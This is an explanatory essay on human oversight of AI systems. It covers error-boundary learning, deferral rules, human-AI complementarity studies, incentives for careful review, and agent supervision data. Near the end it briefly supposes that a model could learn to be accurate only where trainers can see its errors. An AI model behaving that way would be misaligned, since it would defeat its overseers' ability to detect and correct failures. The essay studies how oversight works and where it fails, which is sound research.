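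Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing two features of an AI's pattern of success. Alignment means that the pattern matches what people expected, and clarity means that people are sure what the pattern is. Unlike a person, a calculator can only do arithmetic, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the tool's errors all fell at one end of the scale, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity. The pattern was therefore about equally clear in both groups, and perhaps only clarity affects people's willingness to use a tool.

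This is plausible but untested, because the experiment varied alignment, not clarity. Alternatively, average bids may hide what people learned. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams would show whether this happened.

### Learning a model's pattern of errors

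An overseer could learn a model's weak points even when they differ from a person's. How hard this is may depend on how clear the error boundary is, which is the rule that separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

Suppose a model inspects objects that are small or large, blue or red, and square or round. If the person checking the model knows that it always fails on a single feature, one error on a small blue square leaves three possible rules: it fails on small objects, on blue ones or on square ones. Two more well-chosen objects can show which rule is right. If the model could fail on any combination of the eight kinds of object, the person has to see all eight. Random failures are even harder to predict, because a model that fails on half of all blue objects will still get five in a row right about once in 32 tries, and so appear to handle blue objects reliably.

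*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people predict where an AI will fail. According to Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, it shows that people do form a mental model of when an AI goes wrong, but that this mental model gets weaker as the AI's error boundary becomes more complex and more random. Language models' errors are probably among the harder ones to predict, because they vary from one try to the next and with the wording of the question.

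The experiments with feedback fit this account. Most of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned to divide the work correctly, but they had only two kinds of problem to tell apart, and a coloured border marked each one. In the trivia study, participants had to track four topics over 16 sets, and their estimates for each topic never reached the true scores.

Chosen examples could help people learn faster, as they do for the inspector. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which counterfactual examples (cases altered just enough to change the AI's answer) helped people predict what the AI would do. They also suggest giving people a short introduction to a model's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose simple warnings about where an AI tends to fail. Both suggestions require someone to already know where the model does well or badly, and neither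 study tested them.

An overseer's knowledge of where a model fails can also go out of date when a company updates the model. Imagine a model that reads 100 forms and gets 20 wrong, all of them handwritten. An overseer who has learned this checks every handwritten form and catches all 20 errors. After an update, the model gets only ten forms wrong, but all ten are typed forms that contain tables. The overseer still checks only the handwritten forms, so ten errors get through, whereas none did before the update.

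*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a trade-off between performance and compatibility. An update that keeps the old pattern of errors is easier for people who have learned that pattern, but it may be less accurate than an update that changes it. The pattern can also change when the model stays the same. Changing only the harness, the software around the model, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so overseers may need to relearn where a system fails whenever its harness changes.

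## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the model

Many organisations let a model decide the cases it can and pass the rest to people. In content moderation, for example, a model often catches posts that obviously break the rules, and people judge the ambiguous ones (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). A deferral rule determines when the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Its usual aim is complementarity, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Whether giving people the hard cases achieves this depends partly on whether the model, people or both find those cases hard.

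### A thousand invented cases

Suppose a person and a model could each decide any of 1,000 cases, with these chances of being right:

| Cases | Number | Person right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 500 | 98% | 98% |
| Hard only for the model | 150 | 95% | 60% |
| Hard only for the person | 250 | 60% | 95% |
| Hard for both | 100 | 55% | 55% |

The expected number of correct answers depends on who takes which cases:

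| Division of work | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|
| The person decides everything | 837.5 |
| The model decides everything | 872.5 |
| The person takes the cases that people find hard | 785 |
| The person takes the cases that the model finds hard | 925 |

Sending the person the cases that people find hard does worse than having either the person or the model handle every case. The person gets 250 cases of which the model would have got 95% right, and the model is left with 150 that the person would have handled much better. Someone who assumes that the same cases are hard for both would divide them this way.

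The cases that are easy for both or hard for both give 545 correct answers whoever takes them. Each of the other 400 has a better solver, who is right 95% of the time, and a worse one, who is right 60% of the time. If k of those 400 cases go to the better solver, the total is

545 + 0.95k + 0.60(400 − k) = 785 + 0.35k

Dividing the cases between the person and the model gets more right answers than using the model alone only if k is above 250. A manager who picks the better solver for 60% of these cases does better than chance, but would still get more right answers by giving every case to the model.

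### Two deferral rules

The older deferral rule, known as Chow's rule after the engineer C. K. Chow, uses only the model's confidence. If x stands for everything the model can see about a case, the rule is:

pass the case on if P(model right | x) < t

The threshold t comes from comparing expected losses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing a case to the person has a loss of c, the model's expected loss from answering is 1 − P(model right | x). Passing the case on has the lower expected loss when the model's confidence is below 1 − c, so t = 1 − c. This treats c as the same for every case, which makes sense if the person is always right, or is wrong equally often on every kind of case.

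Learning to defer drops that assumption by also estimating how likely the person is to be right. When all errors cost the same, the best rule is:

pass the case on if P(person right | x) > P(model right | x)

The two rules differ most when the model is unsure of cases that the person also gets wrong. Suppose the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each group of the invented cases. With a threshold of 70%, Chow's rule sends the person the 150 cases that are hard only for the model and the 100 that are hard for both. The team gets 925 cases right, the same as with learning to defer, but the person has to decide 250 cases instead of 150.

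The difference grows if the person has time for only 100 cases. Chow's rule starts with the model's least confident answers, so it would send the 100 cases that are hard for both. The person is no better than the model at these, so the total stays at 872.5. Learning to defer would send 100 of the cases that are hard only for the model and raise the total to 907.5. If the person were right on only 40% of the cases that are hard for both, Chow's rule would lower the total to 857.5.

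Probes and assessors can help estimate when the model will fail, but learning to defer also requires a record of what the person gets right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that whatever decides who answers must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person is better and where the model is. This can be impossible when the person has information that isn't available to the system.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group of patients with similar records. A doctor has learned something decisive from talking to 30% of them, and is right about 95% of those and 70% of the rest. The doctor's average is 77.5%, so a rule based only on the records would send every patient to the model. If the model is right about 80% of both groups, a rule that sent the doctor only the 30% would raise the team's accuracy to 84.5%.

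Nalisnick and colleagues also point out a more basic problem. If a deferral system needed a full description of how the person and the model behave, it could make the predictions itself, without a team.

### Letting people delegate

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared having an AI delegate cases to people with having people delegate cases to the AI, on classification tasks where the AI was more accurate than the people. People and the AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating.

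Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people couldn't tell which cases they would get right. Dislike of algorithms doesn't explain it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them.

In the invented cases, the team's result depends heavily on how well the person can tell which cases are hard. The team would get 925 right if the person gave the model exactly the 350 cases that people find hard, but only 855, fewer than the model alone, if the person's sense of difficulty were useless and they gave it a random half. The AI, by contrast, gained even from working with weak performers. If a model hands a person the tenth of cases where it is right 40% of the time, and the person is right on 60% of them, overall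 accuracy rises by two percentage points.

Those experiments predate today's chatbots. A newer test, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), had an AI split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of (20% of the total) to people. On FACTS, a set of factual questions that take several lookups, people received 48.6% of the subtasks. The combination scored higher than unaided people (45%) or the AI alone (30%).

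On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long stories, people with this help scored 62.5%, the same as the AI, while unaided people scored 37.5%. But the AI had delegated only 0.5% of the subtasks, so nearly all of the benefit must have come from seeing the question broken into parts rather than from good delegation.

### Muting an AI teammate

People delegated better in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 players were experienced, and each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. In one part of the game, any person or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer lost points. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so a team that left an AI unmuted was letting it answer without review.

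One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Those eight got 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every result. They muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

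Their timing was poor, though. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if an AI hadn't interrupted first.

These players had an easier task than Fügener and colleagues' participants in one respect. They could judge an AI's reliability on a topic by watching its results, without having to decide on each question whether they or the AI was better.

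The tournament also gives real counterparts to the groups in the invented table. Gor and colleagues sorted the questions from the part of the game where people and AIs worked together:

| Relative difficulty | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | AIs more accurate by over 20 percentage points | 45% |
| Balanced | None of the other classes | 26% |
| Hard for both | Both below 40% accuracy | 18% |
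| Harder for AI | People more accurate by over 20 percentage points | 11% |

More than half of the questions therefore had a clearly better solver. The writers had tried to create such differences, so these shares don't show how common the differences are in ordinary work.

### How much two sets of answers can add

Instead of assigning a case to the person or the model in advance, an organisation can collect both answers and then choose between them. Results from combining people and AI have been discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 studies in which people worked with AI. According to the summary by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, the combination did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and beat both in only about 30% of cases. The studies run only to mid-2023, so the figures may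 differ for current language models.

Guo and colleagues think the main reason is that people and models make the same mistakes. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of two solvers is right whenever they disagree, so choosing between their answers can only help on those cases. How many there are depends on the error correlation ρ, which for equally accurate solvers is the same as the error consistency measured in the image tests. If the person's error rate is e₁ and the model's is e₂:

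P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

P(disagree) = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × P(both wrong)

When two solvers are each right 75% of the time and the correlation between their correctness, ρ, is 0.4, exactly one of them is right in 22.5% of cases. Always choosing the correct solver in those cases would raise accuracy by 11.25 percentage points over either alone. If ρ is 0.8, exactly one is right in 7.5% of cases, and the maximum gain is 3.75 points.

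Guo and colleagues claim to prove the stronger result that, above a threshold ρ*, no rule using only the two solvers' answers and confidence can beat the better solver. For two equally accurate solvers close to chance, ρ* is roughly their accuracy, a. They assume that each solver's evidence follows a normal distribution and that confidence tracks the strength of that evidence. The result doesn't cover discussions in which people come up with new answers.

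The exact threshold is doubtful. For solvers with the same accuracy, a, the published formula simplifies to a²/(1 − a), which equals a only when accuracy is 50%. At 80% accuracy it gives a threshold of 3.2, which would rule out nothing because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is exact only near chance, yet they use 0.8 as the threshold for solvers who are 80% accurate.

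The outline of their proof also suggests a weaker result, that combining stops helping when choosing the more confident answer in disagreements is right no more often than always trusting the better solver. Two equally accurate solvers are each right in half of their disagreements, so any useful confidence signal should help. With normally distributed evidence, the solvers with 75% accuracy and a ρ of 0.8 could still gain about a quarter of a percentage point by pooling what they know, though so small a gain is hardly worth the trouble.

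When either the person or the model is clearly better, a rule for choosing between them must be more accurate to be useful. If a person and a model disagree on 100 cases and the model is right on 80 of them, a rule that picks the right answer 75 times does worse than always following the model.

Guo and colleagues tested their threshold on existing human data. In the larger dataset, 145 people and 20 models had classified 1,200 images into 16 classes. The formula gives a lower threshold when there are more classes, and here it was 0.19. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which wasn't clearly different from zero.

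This fits the idea that correlated errors limit the gain. But the analysis counts 4,000 person-model pairs, and 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900, so the figures need checking. The results also give little support to the claim that most real teams fail because they are above the threshold. More than half of the pairs tested were below it, and error consistency between people and classifiers was under 0.1 on some of the image tests described earlier.

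### Seven clinical studies

Teams can also fail because people choose badly between two answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right. The team beats both members if and only if two conditions hold:

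P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the right-hand sides are zero. The first condition then means that people are right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI, and the second means the same for when they give way to it.

These conditions require no assumptions about confidence or correlated errors. They only rearrange the statement that the team is more accurate than each member, so they can help explain a result, but predicting one also requires data on how people use the AI.

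Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI advised on every case, so none of the studies tested a deferral system. The last two columns below come from the published counts.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Dropped a right answer when the AI was wrong |
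|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

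The AI's advice improved clinicians' accuracy in all seven studies, but clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone only in the last three, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the hospital would have got more answers right by always using the AI's.

In the four studies where the team did worse than the AI, clinicians overruled the AI too often. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, they kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but rarely dropped a right answer when it was wrong. This doesn't fit the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

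Clinicians deferred to the AI much more readily in the X-ray and colorectal studies, the only two that used a real AI system instead of a simulated one. That could be a coincidence, because the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. In the colitis study, more than half of the improvement over unaided clinicians came from cases where a clinician changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. A second look may have helped clinicians as much as the AI's advice did.

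### When one AI confirms a wrong answer

In another part of Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams answered first, then saw the answers of both their AIs and gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always trusting the right one of the two AIs would have scored 77.6%. When the team and both AIs had started out wrong, the team still reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases, which a rule that only chooses between the given answers could not do.

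When a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, the team failed to take it only 3.9% of the time. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other AI was right, teams missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 47% to 79%. Those 20 cases make up just over half of all the right answers that teams failed to take.

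Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may have been a sensible habit. Their counts include at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other didn't. Siding with the AI that agreed would therefore have been right at least 85% of the time when one of the two AIs was right. These figures are approximate because the breakdown covers more answers than the 1,440 the paper reports in total. An AI that repeats a person's mistake does harm even when the person responds reasonably to agreement.

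The AIs' confidence was little help in settling disagreements. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Choosing the more confident answer makes sense only if one solver's 90% confidence is as reliable as another's.

### Predictable errors or complementary strengths

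A developer could avoid some of these problems by building an AI that fails where people expect it to. People would then know when to take over, and might find its errors easier to catch after it had answered. But an AI with the same strengths and weaknesses as the person has less to add. In the invented example, an AI that matched the person's accuracy in every group would bring the total to 837.5, however the cases were divided. With the original model, the total is 925 if the cases are divided well, but only 785 if the division follows human difficulty.

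Trust makes the choice harder. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who ignores the AI when sure of the answer. When unsure, the person accepts the AI's answer with a probability that depends on how often the two agree in cases where the person is sure:

P(accept when unsure) = 1 − P(AI disagrees when the person is sure)

Suppose a person is right on half of the cases they are unsure about. One AI gets 90% of these unsure cases right but disagrees with the person on 40% of the cases where the person is sure, so the person accepts its answers on 60% of the unsure cases. Together they get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the unsure cases right. Another AI gets 80% of the unsure cases right but disagrees on 10% of the sure cases, so the person accepts its answers 90% of the time. The team does better with this less accurate AI, getting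 77% of the unsure cases right.

Amin and colleagues prove, for a simple type of model, that when agreeing with people conflicts with being accurate on the cases where people are weak, each further step towards agreement reduces that accuracy by more. They propose training one model to imitate people where they are confident and another to be accurate where people are unsure, then showing the answer of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

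| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to match people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to be strong where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, switching by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained to be strong where people are unsure was the least accurate on its own, but the team did better with it than with the AI trained for its own accuracy. However, the researchers simulated the team decisions using their own formula for trust, so the results show what would happen if people behaved as the formula assumes, without testing whether they do.

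The switching system gave the best team result, but the AI alone was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. The system is also unlikely to warn people when they are confidently wrong, because when they are confident it is meant to show them the answer of a model trained to imitate people.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort between projects done with an AI. A worker who judges the AI correctly gets more done as it improves. One who overrates it puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a stronger AI lowers total output. One who underrates it still gains from improvements, but more slowly. As an example of mixed results in practice, Qi and Wang cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed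 AI tools had saved them time, when they had taken 19% longer.

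## Checking AI output when apparent difficulty is a poor guide

Many organisations have a model answer every case and a person check some of the answers, rather than dividing the cases between them in advance. To catch an error, the reviewer has to pick a wrong answer to check and then notice that it is wrong. How hard a case looks can mislead the reviewer at both steps.

### Picking a case and noticing the error

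If the model answers all 1,000 invented cases from the discussion of deferral, it makes 127.5 errors on average. Suppose a reviewer who looks at a wrong answer notices the error as often as they would have solved the case themselves, which is 95% of the time on cases that are hard only for the model and 60% on cases that are hard only for people. Suppose too that the reviewer never rejects a right answer.

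| Cases the reviewer checks | Number | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that people find hard | 350 | 57.5 | 32 |
| A random selection | 350 | 45 | 35 |
| Those that the model finds hard | 250 | 105 | 82 |

A reviewer catches slightly fewer errors by checking the cases that people find hard than by checking cases at random. The hard cases contain more errors, but the reviewer notices only 56% of them, compared with 78% of the errors in a random selection.

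The result changes if people can check answers that they couldn't have worked out themselves. A reviewer who noticed every error would catch 57.5 errors among the cases that people find hard and 45 in a random selection. The two methods catch the same number when the reviewer notices about 63% of the errors in the cases that people find hard.

The reviewer can also introduce errors by changing right answers. The 350 cases that people find hard include 292.5 right answers. If the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 11% of these, the review does more harm than good, even if they correct every error they catch. The 250 cases that the model finds hard include only 145 right answers, and the reviewer could wrongly change 56% of them before the review became harmful.

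### Wrong answers that people accept

The assumption that people notice errors as often as they could solve the case themselves may be too generous. In their second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants a model's output and asked whether it was correct, incorrect or an evasion, or whether they were unsure. Participants rarely made the most dangerous mistake, calling a wrong answer correct, on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. For almost every other combination of task and difficulty, they made it too often to be safe.

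People could tell which questions were hard, and the models made more errors on those questions. Yet people were no more likely to reject answers to hard questions than answers to easier ones, so they did not use their sense of difficulty well.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is hazardous. Their evidence supports this for ordinary users but is weaker for professionals, because most of the participants were not experts and some of the questions were graduate-level chemistry and physics. A chemist would presumably catch more of the errors in chemistry.

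People often suggest showing reviewers why the model gave its answer. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 university graduates, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. A simple AI model suggested an answer. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model.

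The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI suggestion. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the score is

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, it is 0.5.

Each participant saw 19 suggestions, five of them wrong. People accepted wrong suggestions much more often on difficult biographies. Highlighting reduced these errors on easy biographies but helped less as difficulty rose. On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted wrong suggestions slightly more often than people without them.

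The evidence for this pattern is only moderate. The link between difficulty and the effect of highlighting was statistically significant for how often people agreed with a wrong suggestion (p = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues split the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the difference between people with and without highlights wasn't significant in any group. People did better with no AI than with wrong suggestions, even on easy biographies.

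### When checking is easier than solving

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study expected nearly everyone to fail at unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements", but anyone can check a proposed answer by crossing off the letters. Similarly, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can confirm that 89 × 97 is right with one multiplication. In both cases, a reviewer needs only the problem and the proposed answer to check it.

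Fully checking a long sum means doing it again. A reviewer can check the last digit in a second, but this misses errors in the other digits.

Checking can also be hard when an answer is wrong because of something it leaves out. One of Zhou and colleagues' questions asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, in Spain. A reviewer can easily confirm that a proposed city is within range, but has to look at all the others to confirm that no larger city is also within range. A contract summary that omits a key clause poses the same problem, since nothing in the summary looks wrong.

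For judgements such as a diagnosis, there may be no separate test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the highlights failed on hard biographies. Knowing that "patients" influenced the model doesn't help a reader who can't decide between a physician and a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and others, where explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for harder mazes when they made its answer easy to verify. Every maze had one clear solution that people could find with enough effort, so an explanation could save them work.

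An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it gives the reviewer evidence about the case. Zhang and colleagues mention, but didn't test, systems that support a medical recommendation with published research, or a heart diagnosis with a diagram of the murmur.

Some economists already treat ease of checking as a separate property of a task. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) calls a task verifiable if a manager can judge the quality of the AI's output without the worker who normally does the task. An organisation could rate its tasks this way and, only for those that are easy to check, send reviewers the cases that look hard.

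### Why careful review is costly to motivate

Even a reviewer who could find the errors may not bother to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied how much an organisation must pay people to review AI output carefully as AI improves. They found that the pay needed rises sharply when AI fails rarely and unpredictably, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

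Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the model. The organisation can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays for results. A lazy reviewer passes on the AI's answer and still gets paid whenever the AI was right. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If the organisation pays R for each correct final answer, the reviewer's expected gain from checking one case is

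gain = R × p × q − c

Here p is the AI's error rate, q is the chance that a careful check catches an error, and c is the cost of the reviewer's effort. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if R is greater than c/(pq). Suppose a careful check takes effort worth $1 and always finds the error:

| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

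Almost every final answer is correct, so the organisation pays this reward almost every time. If each error costs it $500 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking a case is worth $5 and takes $1 of effort. But the organisation would have to pay a reviewer $100 to do the check. It would do better to accept the errors, and it might even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers alert.

The result depends on who bears the loss from an error. Paying the reviewer $1 for each correct answer and fining them $99 for each wrong one would create the same incentive, at an expected cost of $1 per case. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay can't be negative. That assumption is realistic for most employees, though less so for professionals who can lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

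Random spot checks don't solve the problem if pay still depends on whether the sampled answers are right, because errors are just as rare in the sample. Yin and colleagues also claim that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, and that the cost must grow without limit as errors become rarer.

That can be true only if the number of cases behind each payment stays fixed. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus only if all 100 answers in a batch are right, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who checks nothing gets the bonus 37% of the time, while one who checks everything always gets it. A bonus of $158, or $1.58 per case, then covers the $100 of effort spent checking. A batch of 1,000 cases works equally well at an error rate of 0.1%. However, the organisation would have to know whether all the answers in a batch were right, and that is usually what it hired the reviewer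 to find out.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors: the organisation replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer in a small share of cases and pays reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a $20 bonus makes checking worth $1 per case to the reviewer. The organisation's expected cost is also $1 per case, however rarely the AI itself fails.

Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors are mistakes a person would make, reviewers will practise looking for those, but the model's own errors may look different. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI errors that people corrected. These are real AI errors, but they don't include any that went unnoticed.

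Stronger incentives also have drawbacks for reviewers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses which varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but made the work more mentally demanding and led people to complete fewer tasks.

Predictable failures would make review much cheaper. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of all cases, but reviewers can recognise the tenth of cases that contains every error. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of $10 is enough, and the organisation pays it for only one case in ten. The average cost falls from $100 per case to $1. Wharton therefore advises preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. All of this comes from models of rational workers, so the dollar figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict wages.

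### What each way of reviewing has to get right

Ways of organising review differ in what someone has to know about difficulty for them to work.

| Design | Knowledge of difficulty it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing cases that look hard | That the model fails where people would | Misses errors on easy-looking cases |
| Reviewing cases where the model is uncertain | Where this model is likely to fail | Misses confident errors |
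| Random audits | None | Catch few errors |
| Comparing independent models | That the models fail on different cases | Misses errors that the models share |
| Training on easy items | Which answers people can check | Good behaviour may not carry over to hard items |

A reviewer with time to check 250 of the invented cases would catch about 23 errors by choosing those that look hard to people, 25 by choosing at random, and 82 by choosing exactly the ones the model finds hard. No real uncertainty signal is that accurate, but if 150 of the 250 cases it flagged were ones the model finds hard, the reviewer would still catch about 51 errors. A mediocre signal can therefore be a much better guide to what to check than human difficulty, though models' own ratings of difficulty were often only slightly better than chance.

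In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they were shown a confident AI prediction. The best policy they identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond dividing the cases this way. Nobody checks the AI's confident answers under this policy, so its safety depends on how accurate the AI's confidence is.

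Random audits can test whether the flags work. Suppose the reviewer spends 200 of the 250 checks on flagged cases and 50 on randomly chosen unflagged ones. If the flags are perfect, this catches about 15 fewer errors than spending all 250 on flagged cases. But in those 50 random checks, the reviewer would find about one error if the flags were perfect and about five if they were no better than chance, so finding several errors would suggest that the flags don't work.

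An audit counts only the errors that the reviewer notices. In the random selection of 350 cases, the reviewer would find errors in about 10% when the true rate is nearly 13%. On the cases that people find hard, the reviewer would find 9% when the true rate is 16%, so the model would look safest where people are worst at checking it. The organisation can correct for this by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewer misses.

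A person can look at the cases where two models disagree, without having to guess which cases are hard. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap, as it does with a person and a model. The next table applies correlations from earlier sections to the 127.5 errors, assuming yes-or-no questions and a second model as accurate as the first.

| Correlation between the models | Where it comes from | Errors exposed | Errors both models make |
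|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated errors | 111 | 16 |
| 0.42 | Two leading models on software tasks | 64 | 63 |
| 0.56 | Two image classifiers trained on crowd labels | 49 | 79 |
| 0.71 | Two image networks on altered pictures | 32 | 95 |

These correlations come from quite different tasks, and the first two measured ones are only roughly equivalent to a correlation between errors. Still, with this much overlap, comparing two models' answers would miss about half of the errors or more. The comparison should catch more errors on open-ended questions, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers. Agreement can also give false reassurance, as it did in the trivia tournament when an AI repeated a team's mistake.

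A second model is most useful as a check if it was trained differently from the first. On the handwriting test, a specially trained model got 68 samples right that all nine other models got wrong. Comparing any two of those nine would have revealed an error on these samples only where their wrong answers differed.

Training on easy items addresses the problem before review begins. People reward or correct a model only on questions whose answers they can judge reliably, hoping it will also behave well on the rest. "Easy" should mean easy to check here. That includes long anagrams, even though they are hard to solve, but excludes many questions about cities that look simple.

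The hope may fail because a model could learn to be accurate only where the trainers can see errors. Zhou and colleagues propose collecting large sets of human difficulty expectations and judgements of outputs, then training AI supervisors on them, though they didn't build such a system. One aim would be to make the remaining errors easier for people to predict and notice.

### Supervising agents on simple and complex tasks

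An agent takes many steps before it delivers a result, so its supervisor can check individual steps as well as the finished work. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give to agents that run on its models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a command) on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

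On complex tasks, 33% of steps had no human involvement, compared with 13% on simpler tasks. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so people seem to supervise them less where failure is more likely.

But complex tasks also involve more steps. If a simple task takes five tool calls and a complex one takes a hundred, people would be involved in about four steps of the first and 67 of the second. Anthropic analysed this kind of data one call at a time and couldn't reconstruct how the steps fit together. The percentages also don't show how carefully people checked the work, since clicking "approve" and reading every changed line could both count as involvement.

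Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom but didn't step in much more often to compensate. The Decoder's article gives several possible reasons for the growing autonomy, including greater trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

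When users have to approve every action an agent takes, they soon have little reason to read the actions, because nearly all of them are fine. This is the weakness Bastani and Cachon describe. Users can instead let the agent run and interrupt when something seems wrong, which takes less effort but requires them to recognise a failure while it is developing. People may be bad at that when an AI works differently from a person, as the students in the spaceship experiment were.

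Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but that figure isn't evidence that people could safely supervise tasks of that length less closely.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

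- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
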